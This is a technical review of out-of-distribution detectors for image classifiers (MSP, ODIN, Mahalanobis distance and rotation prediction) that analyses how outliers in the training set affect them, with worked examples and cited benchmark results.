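# Out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers when the training data already contain outliers: supervised and unsupervised detectors compared

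## What is a contaminated training set, and why does it matter for detecting unfamiliar images?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the classes from a training set of labelled examples. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 small training images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 can only output one of these ten classes, so it labels a photograph of a house number as one of them, sometimes with high confidence.

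Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify images that fall outside the distribution a classifier's builders want it to handle, usually because they show none of its classes. Images from that distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Many detectors are small additions to an already trained classifier. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) describes these "post-hoc" detectors as leaving the network unchanged and adding a scoring function, which turns each image into a single number, the OOD score. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags every image whose score falls on the wrong side of it.

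Li, Kang and Kim (2025) report in *Beyond Clean Training Data* that nearly all existing methods assume the training data contain only in-distribution (ID) images, a condition that real applications rarely meet. The assumption also helps define the field. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) place OOD detection among the disciplines that start from an entirely normal training set, and contrast it with anomaly detection, where the data are unfiltered and may include some abnormal samples.

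A contaminated training set breaks the assumption that all training images are in-distribution, because it includes some OOD images among the examples from which the classifier learns. A detector learns what is familiar from this same set. If the set includes images of house numbers, they become in some sense familiar, and the detector may fail to flag them as outliers.

### Scoring a detector by hand

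We need a measure of how well a detector works to judge how much harm contamination does. There are two standard measures, and we can compute both from ten made-up scores. Suppose a higher score means "more likely OOD", and a detector gives five ID images the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and five OOD images the scores 0.25, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD image gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID image. It depends only on how the scores rank the images, so it requires no threshold. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With five images on each side, there are 25 pairs. The OOD image at 0.25 scores higher than three of the ID images, the one at 0.50 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. That makes 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 22 pairs out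 of 25, so the AUROC is 0.88.

FPR95 fixes the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, then measures the share of OOD images it wrongly accepts as ID. Lower is better. In this small example, accepting four of the five ID images would reach only 80%, so the threshold must accept all five, which means accepting every score up to 0.60. Two of the five OOD images (0.25 and 0.50) are then accepted too, so FPR95 is 40%. The measure is sensitive to individual ID images with unusually high scores. If the ID image at 0.60 had scored 0.35 instead, FPR95 would halve to 20%, while AUROC would rise only from 0.88 to 0.92.

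### Contamination as a mixture

Let P be the distribution of ID images and Q the distribution from which the outliers come. A contaminated training set is then a sample from

P_train = (1 − ε)P + εQ,

where ε, the contamination rate, is the fraction of the training set that consists of outliers. One can picture a biased coin. For each training image the coin decides whether to draw from Q (with probability ε) or from P, and nobody writes down how it fell. At ε = 0.1, a set the size of CIFAR-10 holds about 5,000 outliers. If all of them are house numbers, they outnumber every genuine class, because the remaining 45,000 images leave only 4,500 for each of the ten.

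The density of the contaminated training set is p_train(x) = (1 − ε)p(x) + εq(x), where p is the density of the in-distribution P, q is the density of the outliers, and ε is the fraction of outliers. If P almost never produces an image x, a clean training set would contain nothing like it, but the contaminated set has a density of about εq(x) there. This density depends on both ε and how tightly the outliers cluster, so a thousand near-identical outliers produce a higher density around them than a thousand unrelated ones.

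The probability that a particular training image is an outlier follows from Bayes' rule:

P(outlier | x) = εq(x) / [(1 − ε)p(x) + εq(x)].

This formula needs p, q and ε separately, but the training images supply only the sum. The same data would arise if ε were 0 and P were broader and included house numbers. Cleaning a dataset therefore requires something besides its images, such as labels, examples of known outliers, or an assumption about what outliers are like.

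*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that in outlier detection, a neighbouring field, "in-distribution" refers to the majority of observations in a contaminated dataset, whereas in OOD detection the training data define it. Taken literally, the OOD detection definition would make every outlier in the training set an ID image. With a contaminated training set, P should therefore mean the images the classifier ought to handle, whatever else the set contains.

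### Outliers are not the same as wrong labels

*Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the names that most later work uses for two kinds of wrong label. A label is open-set noise if the image's true class is missing from the list of known classes, and closed-set noise if the true class is on the list but the label names a different one. In CIFAR-10, a house number labelled "cat" is an outlier with an open-set noisy label, while a dog labelled "cat" is closed-set noise because dogs are one of the dataset's classes. To build an open-set version of CIFAR-10, Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced some of its images with outside ones, including digits from SVHN (a collection of house-number photographs), and kept the old labels. "Open-set contamination" below means outliers in the training set, each carrying the label of some ID class or, in unlabelled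 data, no label.

In the mixture model, every image still comes from P under closed-set noise, so this noise cannot harm a detector built without any labels. Open-set contamination adds images from outside P, which can in principle affect any detector that learns from the training images.

Where the line runs between the two depends on the class list. Garg, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *AEON*, give the example of pictures filed under "Airplane". A bird there is closed-set noise if "bird" is one of the classes, and a helicopter is open-set noise if "helicopter" is not. Add a helicopter class, and the same photograph with the same wrong label turns into closed-set noise. Or take a leopard filed under "cat", which *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) counts as open-set. Someone who wants "cat" to cover the whole cat family would call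 that label correct. "OOD" is never a property of an image alone. It is a relation between the image and the classes that the classifier is supposed to know, and someone has to decide what those are. For the same reason the supplement to *Beyond Clean Training Data* notes that the OOD share of ImageNet-1k, a training set with a thousand classes, has no value until somebody specifies what counts as OOD. (Test sets have the same trouble, which makes measuring a detector harder.)

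Even with a fixed list of classes, the boundary between closed-set and open-set noise is blurry. Wang and colleagues replaced 40% of the images in CIFAR-10 and tested a method called Forward, which assumes that every mislabelled image has a true class on the list. Forward raised accuracy from 58.63% to 66.77% when the replacements were shrunken ImageNet pictures, but only from 56.44% to 56.70% when they were house numbers. The researchers suspect that some of the ImageNet pictures look enough like CIFAR-10 classes to behave as closed-set noise.

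### Why accuracy may give no warning

The evidence conflicts on whether a contaminated training set can be recognized by the classifier's lower accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training reached 84.85% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 62.92% when images from CIFAR-100 (a sister dataset with a hundred other classes) replaced 40% of the training set, and 62.38% with 40% closed-set noise. Both kinds of noise therefore lowered accuracy by about 22 percentage points.

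More recent results look quite different. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) also put CIFAR-100 images with arbitrary labels into CIFAR-10 and found an accuracy of 95.11% at a contamination rate of 30%, close to what clean training gives. It reported the same accuracy at 60%, which is odd, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the direction agrees with other work. In *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) added randomly labelled outside images to CIFAR-10 and found that the harm to accuracy faded as they added more, while randomly labelled images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes kept lowering accuracy. Their set-up was milder than replacement, since they kept all the genuine images. Wang and colleagues also used a small network with no data augmentation (such as random crops and flips), which probably explains part of the difference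 from these later results.

Outliers can be expected to reduce accuracy less than wrong labels do. A dog labelled "cat" conflicts with the correctly labelled dogs, but a house number labelled "cat" doesn't conflict with anything the network learns about dogs or cats, and a large enough network can memorize it separately. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, removing the outliers and retraining lowered accuracy, to 93.77% at the 30% rate and 90.98% at the 60% rate. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would therefore keep the outliers. But accuracy on ID images doesn't measure how the network responds to a house number, and the detector's job is to flag such images.

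### What the damage depends on

The contamination rate is the obvious factor, but it can't be determined from the total error rate alone. *EvidentialMix* (2020) describes a noisy dataset by the share of images that are wrongly labelled, ρ, the share of those that are closed-set errors, ω, and the source of the outliers. The contamination rate is then ε = ρ(1 − ω), so a dataset with 40% wrong labels could have an ε anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

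How the outliers are labelled may matter as much. Suppose 5,000 images of house numbers are labelled at random from the ten classes. The labels carry no information, so unless the network memorises each image, the best it can do is give every class a probability of 10%. Many detectors use such low confidence to identify unfamiliar images. If all 5,000 are instead labelled "cat", the network can learn that rule and will confidently classify new house numbers as cats. Wei and colleagues deliberately trained on outside images with random labels, and OOD detection improved. However, they knew which images were outliers and drew new labels for them in every pass through the data, which made memorisation impossible. In an ordinary contaminated set the labels are fixed, and the network has time to memorise them.

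Experimenters tend to choose labels at random, and the supplement to *Beyond Clean Training Data* describes doing so. Garg and colleagues object that in real datasets the wrong label depends on the image. Web searches seem to produce both kinds of wrong label. Wang and colleagues mention that a search for "jasmine" returns a cartoon character as well as the plant, so the wrong images share one label. But Krause, Sapp and colleagues (2015) searched for thousands of species by name in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* and found images such as maps of a bird's habitat. Such maps can turn up under many species, which is closer to random labelling.

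The measured effect of contamination means little without knowing whether the test outliers came from the same source as the training outliers. In the ten-score example above, the OOD images at 0.80 and 0.90 could be house numbers. If training on house numbers made them look familiar, their scores might fall to 0.08 and 0.15, above only one and two of the ID scores, respectively. The number of correctly ranked pairs would then drop from 22 to 15, AUROC would fall from 0.88 to 0.60, and FPR95 would double to 80%. If the test had contained no house numbers, the same training set might have left AUROC and FPR95 unchanged.

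### How common contamination is

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that the datasets researchers usually use to train their detectors, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, are carefully curated. Datasets that come straight from a search engine lack this curation, and researchers have counted the outliers in some of them by hand.

The largest count comes from WebVision, a set of 2.4 million images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *WebVision Database*, collected them from Google and Flickr by searching for the thousand concepts of an ImageNet benchmark. They had three crowd workers check the label of each of 200 images per concept. At least two workers judged the label correct for about 66% of the images, and none did for about 20%. The results varied widely by concept, with 199 of the 200 images passing for "tractor" but only 24 for "lighter". The votes don't separate outliers from closed-set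 noise, so they cannot be used to calculate ε.

Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021) did separate them in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, by hand-sorting three random samples of 2,000 images from the first 50 classes of WebVision.

| | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Correct label | 70.30% |
| Outlier | 24.38% |
| Closed-set noise | 5.32% |

So ε was about 0.24, and outliers made up roughly four-fifths of all the errors. This value of ε is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. The three samples contained 460, 429 and 573 outliers, which is more variation than random draws of that size should produce, probably because the sorting was not equally strict each time. The estimate also covers only 50 of WebVision's 1,000 classes, which differ greatly from one another.

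Krause and colleagues checked 1,000 search results for each of several groups of categories and counted the images that showed nothing from the domain, such as results of a bird search with no bird in them. The share was highest for butterflies and moths, at 34.2%. These shares would underestimate ε for a classifier with a short list of species, because they leave out birds of unlisted species, which are also outliers.

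These counts all date from 2021 or earlier and cover only image search. Salehi and colleagues describe anomaly-detection methods as relying on anomalies being rare, but by these counts, outliers make up a fifth to a third of the images in bad cases. A dataset can also be noisy without being contaminated. According to *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise* (2022), Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures widely used in research on label errors, contains only closed-set noise, so a detector's results on it show how it handles wrong labels, not outliers.

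## What do the four detectors compute, and what supervision does each use?

The four standard detectors learn different things from the training set, so outliers in it can affect them in different ways. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) and ODIN use only a trained classifier. The Mahalanobis detector also uses averages computed over the training images. Rotation prediction can be trained without class labels.

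### Maximum softmax probability

A classifier with K classes produces K numbers for an image x, the logits f_1(x), …, f_K(x). The softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

The MSP is the largest of these probabilities, and the detector treats an input with a low MSP as OOD. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a simple baseline for later methods to beat. Salehi and colleagues credit the same paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

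If a classifier with the classes dog, cat and truck gives a photograph of a dog the logits 4, 2 and 0, the exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1.00, which sum to 62.99. Dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the MSP is 0.867. If the dog logit were 5, the MSP would be 0.946. The exponential makes the probabilities very sensitive to the logits, which is one reason classifiers so often give their top class a high probability.

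The MSP can't be read as the chance that the classifier is right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average MSP was 91%. The detector still works to the extent that ID images score higher than OOD images. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average MSP of 72% on photographs of scenes, yet the AUROC was 0.95. Across nine pairs of ID and OOD image sets, AUROC ranged from 0.85 (typeset letters against handwritten digits) to 0.99.

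### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, left the classifier as it was and added two steps before reading off the top probability. The first divides every logit by a temperature T:

S_k(x; T) = exp(f_k(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T).

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. At T = 10, the dog's logits become 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the top probability drops from 0.867 to 0.402. At T = 1000 it is 0.334, barely above one third. Every image's score gets squeezed towards 1/K in this way, which would be pointless if the order of the images stayed the same. With three or more classes, the order can change. Suppose an outside image gets the logits 2.7, 0 and 0:

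| Temperature | Dog photograph (4, 2, 0) | Outside image (2.7, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.867 | 0.882 |
| T = 10 | 0.402 | 0.396 |
| T = 1000 | 0.33400 | 0.33393 |

MSP ranks the outside image as the more familiar of the two, and a higher temperature corrects this. At T = 1 the score depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the next highest, which is small for the dog because its "cat" logit is also high. Liang and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to show that at a high temperature the score depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others. That average is 3 for the dog and 2.7 for the outside image. With two classes there is only one gap, so temperature can't change the ranking. In a real network, they likewise found that a dog from CIFAR-10 had a high cat logit and a much lower truck logit, while the lower logits of an outside image were close together.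 The benefit levelled off above a temperature of about 100.

The second step changes the image itself. Let ŷ be the predicted class. ODIN computes how the log of its probability responds to each pixel value, and shifts every pixel value by a small amount η in whichever direction raises that probability:

x̃ = x + η · sign(∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x; T)).

ODIN's score is S_ŷ(x̃; T), and a low score means OOD. The step shifts pixels in the opposite direction from an adversarial attack, which lowers the network's confidence in the right answer. To first order, the shift raises the log score by η times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images with the same score, so ID images tend to gain more. Suppose an ID image and an OOD image both score 0.80 at T = 1, and their sums are 100 and 50. With η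 = 0.0012, their scores rise to about 0.90 and 0.85, so a threshold can separate them. If η is too large, the first-order approximation fails and detection gets worse.

To choose T and η, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images for each OOD dataset in their tests, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of η, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects that this gives a separate η for every OOD dataset, and proposes a way to choose η without OOD images. The objection matters for reading the original results because users in the field rarely have 1,000 samples of the OOD data they will encounter.

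| Network and training set | OOD images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet crops | 34.7% | 4.3% | 0.953 | 0.991 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet crops | 38.9% | 23.4% | 0.929 | 0.942 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet crops | 67.8% | 17.3% | 0.830 | 0.971 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet crops | 66.6% | 43.9% | 0.820 | 0.908 |
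| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% | 0.766 | 0.778 |

DenseNet and Wide ResNet are two network designs, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The widely quoted fall from 34.7% to 4.3% was measured on only one of the two designs, and ODIN helped the other much less. ODIN made almost no difference when the OOD images came from the same dataset but from classes the network had not seen.

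### Mahalanobis distance

A classifier can be confident about an image far from all its training data if the image is also far from the boundaries between classes. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) therefore measured distance to the training data directly, in the network's feature space. The features h(x) are the numbers the network computes just before the logits, 512 of them in one of their networks.

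The detector first averages the features of the N_c training images that carry label c, and then estimates one covariance matrix for all classes together:

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{i: y_i = c} h(x_i),

Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i: y_i = c} (h(x_i) − μ_c)(h(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ.

For a new image it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

D(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

A large D means OOD. Lee and colleagues use −D as a confidence score, so a low score means OOD in their paper. The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the training images vary along it. Suppose two features are uncorrelated within classes and have variances 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from the nearest mean along the first feature has D = 4/4 = 1, which is unremarkable, but an image 2 units away along the second has D = 4/0.25 = 16. The Euclidean distance is 2 in both cases.

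Lee and colleagues justify the method by linking softmax classifiers to classifiers that assume Gaussian features. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share one covariance matrix, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The converse doesn't hold, so a softmax classifier's features may well be far from Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues claim only that they "might" be Gaussian. In support, they report that assigning each image to the nearest class mean, by Mahalanobis distance, classified about as accurately as the softmax did.

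Both μ_c and Σ are plain averages over every training image, without the protection against stray images that robust estimates offer.

The full detector has two more parts. One is an input step like ODIN's, which shifts each pixel value by η in the direction that brings the image closer to its nearest class mean:

x̂ = x − η · sign(∇ₓ D(x)).

The other part repeats the calculation at several layers of the network, with separate means and covariances, and adds up the results with a weight for each layer. Lee and colleagues fitted these weights by logistic regression, a standard method for telling two groups apart, on a small validation set of images marked as ID or OOD. Their step-by-step test used a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD images:

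| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis with input step | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

Distance alone performed better than MSP but clearly worse than ODIN. The detector outperformed ODIN only with the input step or the layer weights, and Lee and colleagues tuned both on images of house numbers, the same kind they used for testing.

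This detector uses the class labels twice, first to train the network that produces the features and then to compute the means. The second use may be unnecessary. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version that ignores the classes when measuring distance did almost as well as the original. That version still depends on labels, because its features come from a network trained as a classifier.

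### Rotation prediction

The rotation detector needs no human labels. It rotates each training image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and trains a network to predict which rotation was applied. To do this for cars, the network must learn what an upright car looks like. The hope is that it will predict rotations poorly for images of other things.

*Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (Golan and El-Yaniv, 2018) introduced the general approach, with dozens of transformations. The method applies every transformation to a test image and records the probabilities that the network assigns. A simple version of the score averages the probability of the correct transformation, so a low value means OOD. The main version fits a probability distribution to the network's outputs on the training images and measures how typical the test image's outputs are under it. The simple version did only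 slightly worse.

With four rotations, one can equally score an image by the average prediction loss:

L_rot(x) = ¼ Σ_r −log p(r | R_r(x)), for r = 0°, 90°, 180°, 270°,

where R_r(x) is the image turned by r and p(r | ·) is the probability that the network gives to that rotation. A high loss means OOD. If the network gives the four correct answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85, the loss is 0.11. If it gives them 0.60, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, the loss is 0.96. Guessing all four at 0.25 would cost 1.39.

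Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, tested label-free versions on a hard task. For each CIFAR-10 class in turn, they trained a network on that class alone and treated the other nine as OOD. They used labels only to select the images, not to train the network. Mean AUROC over the ten classes was 0.833 when the network predicted only rotations and 0.901 when it also predicted small shifts of the image. A one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the training data, reached 0.588 on raw pixels. Rotation alone did much better for automobiles (0.945) than for airplanes (0.719) or cats (0.700), probably in part because photos nearly always show cars upright but can show airplanes at any angle.

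Where class labels are available, the rotation task can share a network with the classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues gave one network two outputs, or "heads", one for the class and one for the rotation, and trained it on the sum of the two losses. Their score combines the rotation loss with a measure of how far the class probabilities are from uniform, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(U ‖ p) = Σ_k (1/K) log((1/K) / p_k(x)).

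The printed formula adds the two terms, which can't be quite right because the divergence is high for confident predictions, which point to ID, while the rotation loss is high for OOD. The plus sign is presumably a slip for a minus, since L_rot(x) − KL(U ‖ p) would make sense as a score where high means OOD.

With CIFAR-10 as the training set and eight kinds of OOD image, this combination raised mean AUROC from 0.914 for MSP to 0.962. AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.989 for house numbers, and from 0.872 to 0.909 for CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like CIFAR-10's. Only AUROC is safe to compare with the earlier tables, because some papers, apparently including this one, compute FPR95 the other way round, as the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images.

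### Three meanings of "supervised"

Researchers call these detectors supervised or unsupervised for different reasons. One is class-label supervision, which means using the labels of the ID classes to build the detector. MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector all use these labels, since each needs a trained classifier.

Detectors can also use outlier supervision, which means training or tuning the detector on images marked as OOD. The original experiments used such images to set ODIN's T and η and the Mahalanobis detector's η and layer weights. Outlier exposure goes further and trains the network itself on a large collection of auxiliary outliers. Choosing a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images doesn't count as outlier supervision, because it requires only ID images.

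In anomaly detection, supervision also depends on whether the training data are known to be normal. Golan and El-Yaniv describe the basic problem as one where every training image is known to be normal. They consider it easier when the user also has an unlabelled sample containing some anomalies, because the user knows which sample is which and can compare the two to learn what the anomalies look like. A user who has only a contaminated training set cannot make this comparison.

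| Detector | Class labels | Marked outliers | Relies on clean training images for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Yes | No | Classifier |
| ODIN, original | Yes | Yes, for T and η | Classifier |
| ODIN, fixed settings | Yes | No | Classifier |
| Mahalanobis, original | Yes | Yes, for η and layer weights | Classifier, means and covariances |
| Mahalanobis, final features, fixed η | Yes | No | Classifier, means and covariance |
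| Rotation, label-free | No | No | Rotation network |
| Rotation as an extra head | Yes | No | Shared network |

Every row has an entry in the last column. None of the four detectors checks whether its training images are free of outliers, so all four depend on the assumption that they are. In anomaly detection, this assumption counts as a form of supervision, and it is false when the dataset is contaminated.

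Published labels don't match any single column. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (Kaur, Ji and colleagues, 2023) classes the Mahalanobis detector as supervised, MSP and ODIN as unsupervised, and rotation prediction as self-supervised. It calls a detector supervised if it needs an OOD dataset for training. By that test MSP is unsupervised, even though it requires a classifier trained on labelled data. ODIN is harder to classify because, like the Mahalanobis detector, it uses outliers marked as such to set its parameters, and both detectors need those outliers to resemble the ones that will come later. One could still argue that the Mahalanobis detector's logistic regression is training, while picking the best of 210 combinations of T and η for ODIN is only tuning.

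Hendrycks and colleagues use "fully supervised" in two senses. They apply it to outlier exposure, where the supervision comes from outliers, and to the representations behind detectors like MSP, where it comes from class labels. They also call the one-class support vector machine unsupervised, although in their experiment it learned only from images of one known class. Their main finding, that self-supervision can surpass full supervision, is a comparison with outlier exposure, so it provides little evidence about whether class labels help. In the single-class CIFAR-10 test, the label-free detector scored 0.901, a network trained with outlier exposure scored 0.873, and the two combined scored 0.956.

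### The ranking without tuning outliers

If ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector owe their lead to marked outliers, they should lose it when those outliers are gone. Lee and colleagues tried this by tuning both detectors on adversarial images instead, which one can make from ID images alone. These are their AUROC results for the 34-layer ResNet with house numbers as the OOD images:

| Detector and tuning images | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
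|---|---|---|
| MSP, no tuning | 0.899 | 0.795 |
| ODIN, house numbers | 0.967 | 0.939 |
| ODIN, adversarial images | 0.865 | 0.720 |
| Mahalanobis, house numbers | 0.991 | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis, adversarial images | 0.955 | 0.844 |

ODIN fell below the baseline it was meant to improve. Liang and colleagues had written that the choice among OOD datasets for tuning appears unimportant, but adversarial images are evidently a poor substitute for those datasets. The Mahalanobis detector still outperformed MSP, but by much less. Lee and colleagues also state that their detector, tuned on adversarial images, outperforms even ODIN tuned on real outliers. That is true for many of their dataset pairs, but not for the two in the table.

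A broader comparison came from Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, who trained the same network design in the same way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They combined these with seven OOD datasets into 16 usable pairs. In the untuned condition, ODIN ran at T = 1000 with no input step, and the Mahalanobis detector used only the final features, also with no input step. In the tuned condition, each detector got whichever settings worked best on the test pair itself, which is more generous than any real user could be. The table counts the pairs, out of 16, on which one detector had the higher AUROC:

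| | Untuned, all training data | Tuned, all training data | Untuned, 10% of data | Tuned, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 14 | 13 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 11 | 3 | 6 |

When all the training data were used, removing the outliers hardly changed the ranking. ODIN's advantage over MSP therefore doesn't depend on tuning, at least at a high fixed temperature. Lee and colleagues' poor results for ODIN suggest that tuning on the wrong images can be worse than not tuning at all.

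This comparison has several limits. The counts don't show when a detector still wins but by a smaller margin. The Mahalanobis detector had no layer weights in either condition, so the comparison omits the part of that detector that used marked outliers most directly. The settings tried for ODIN included T = 1 with no input step, which is the same as MSP, so a tuned ODIN should never lose to MSP, yet it lost on two pairs with the full data. Variation between runs may explain this, and if so, a difference of one or two pairs is not meaningful.

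The amount of training data mattered far more than tuning. With a tenth of the data, the number of pairs on which the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN fell from 12 to three. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this drop to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. For 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 images.

They also built two toy datasets to show why no detector is best in every case. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both the ID points and the boundary between the two classes. The classifier is very confident about them, so MSP's AUROC is 0, while distance to the nearest training point gives an AUROC of 1. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary and to a few stray ID points. There, MSP's AUROC is 1 and the distance score's is 0.325.

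Later results have not restored a clear ranking of the detectors. In 2021, Salehi and colleagues still described MSP as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat. Kaur and colleagues reproduce a test in which the classifier had learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the OOD images showed water or land with no bird. MSP detected 25% of them, ODIN 23% and the Mahalanobis detector 31%. In a second test, the classifier had learned to tell grey from non-grey hair, and the OOD images showed bald men. The detection rates were 16%, 19% and 21%, respectively. After training on clean data, all three detectors apparently treated the background, or the man's face, as familiar. Neither these tests nor the 16-pair comparison included rotation prediction, so comparing it with ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on clean data relies on separate papers that used different networks.

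## What do training outliers do to softmax confidence and ODIN?

MSP and ODIN both use the classifier's outputs, so training outliers affect them by changing what the classifier learns. The direction of the change depends on the outliers' labels. One can calculate its size for an idealised classifier, but real networks deviate from the calculated value because they can memorise individual images.

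### The probabilities that training aims at

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_k(x) for an image x with label k. Suppose that many training images look like x, and that a fraction t_k of them carry label k. Their average loss is

−Σ_k t_k log p_k(x) = H(t) + KL(t ‖ p).

H(t) is the entropy of the labels, which the network can't change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if p_k(x) = t_k for every class. So the network does best by reproducing the label shares.

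In a contaminated set, these shares come from two populations. Let η_k(x) be the true probability that an ID image x belongs to class k (the subscript distinguishes it from ODIN's step size η), and let r_k be the share of outliers that carry label k. At x, the ID images contribute a density of (1 − ε)p(x)η_k(x) to label k, and the outliers contribute εq(x)r_k. Dividing by the total density gives

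p(k|x) = [(1 − ε)p(x)η_k(x) + εq(x)r_k] / [(1 − ε)p(x) + εq(x)].

This is a weighted average of η_k(x) and r_k, and the weight on r_k is the probability that x is an outlier.

If ε = 0.05, there are ten classes, and a house number is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p, then the weight on r_k is 0.05 × 1000 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 1000) = 0.981. If the outliers have random labels, they contribute 0.098 to the probability of each class. Even if the remaining 0.019 all goes to one class, the MSP is at most 0.117. Most ID images have a far higher MSP, so a threshold easily separates them from the house number. If every outlier is labeled "cat", the probability of "cat" is at least 0.981, and the MSP hardly distinguishes the house number from a cat.

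| q/p at the image | Probability that it is an outlier | Random labels: highest possible MSP | All labelled "cat": lowest possible p(cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.955 | 0.050 |
| 19 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.981 | 0.117 | 0.981 |

Lowering the contamination rate helps less than one might expect, because a few outliers are enough to determine the target in a region where ID images almost never occur. At ε = 0.01 and q/p = 1000, the outlier probability is still 0.910, so the bounds in the last row become 0.181 and 0.910. For an ordinary dog photograph, q/p is close to zero and the target barely changes, so nearly all the change in AUROC should come from the scores of OOD images.

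Training on clean data gives the network no comparable target for house numbers. With ε = 0 the formula reduces to η_k(x), but no training images lie near x to enforce it, so the network's output there depends on how it extrapolates from cats and trucks. MSP works on clean data to the extent that this extrapolation happens to give lower confidence. When the training data contain outliers, the network learns from those examples instead of extrapolating, which can improve or worsen detection.

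Real labels will often fall between the two extremes. If half of the house numbers are labeled "cat" and half are labeled "truck", the MSP in the example is about 0.5. The shares can also vary with the image, so that r_k becomes r_k(x). The same training set can then make some outliers easier to detect and others harder.

### Random labels that keep changing

Wei and colleagues came close to testing the random-label half of the formula. They trained a 40-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Each training step used 128 CIFAR-10 images and 128 outside images from a collection of 300,000, with images of CIFAR classes removed. They gave every outside image a new random label in each epoch.

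Redrawing the labels makes this almost the same as outlier exposure. If all K labels are equally likely, the expected loss on an outside image is

−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x),

which is exactly the loss that outlier exposure uses to push the probabilities towards 1/K. The two methods differ only in the randomness around that average. Their results for MSP were accordingly close (all values are AUROC):

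| OOD test images | Ordinary training | Random labels, redrawn | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.927 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| Places365 scenes | 0.874 | 0.975 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.946 | 0.949 |
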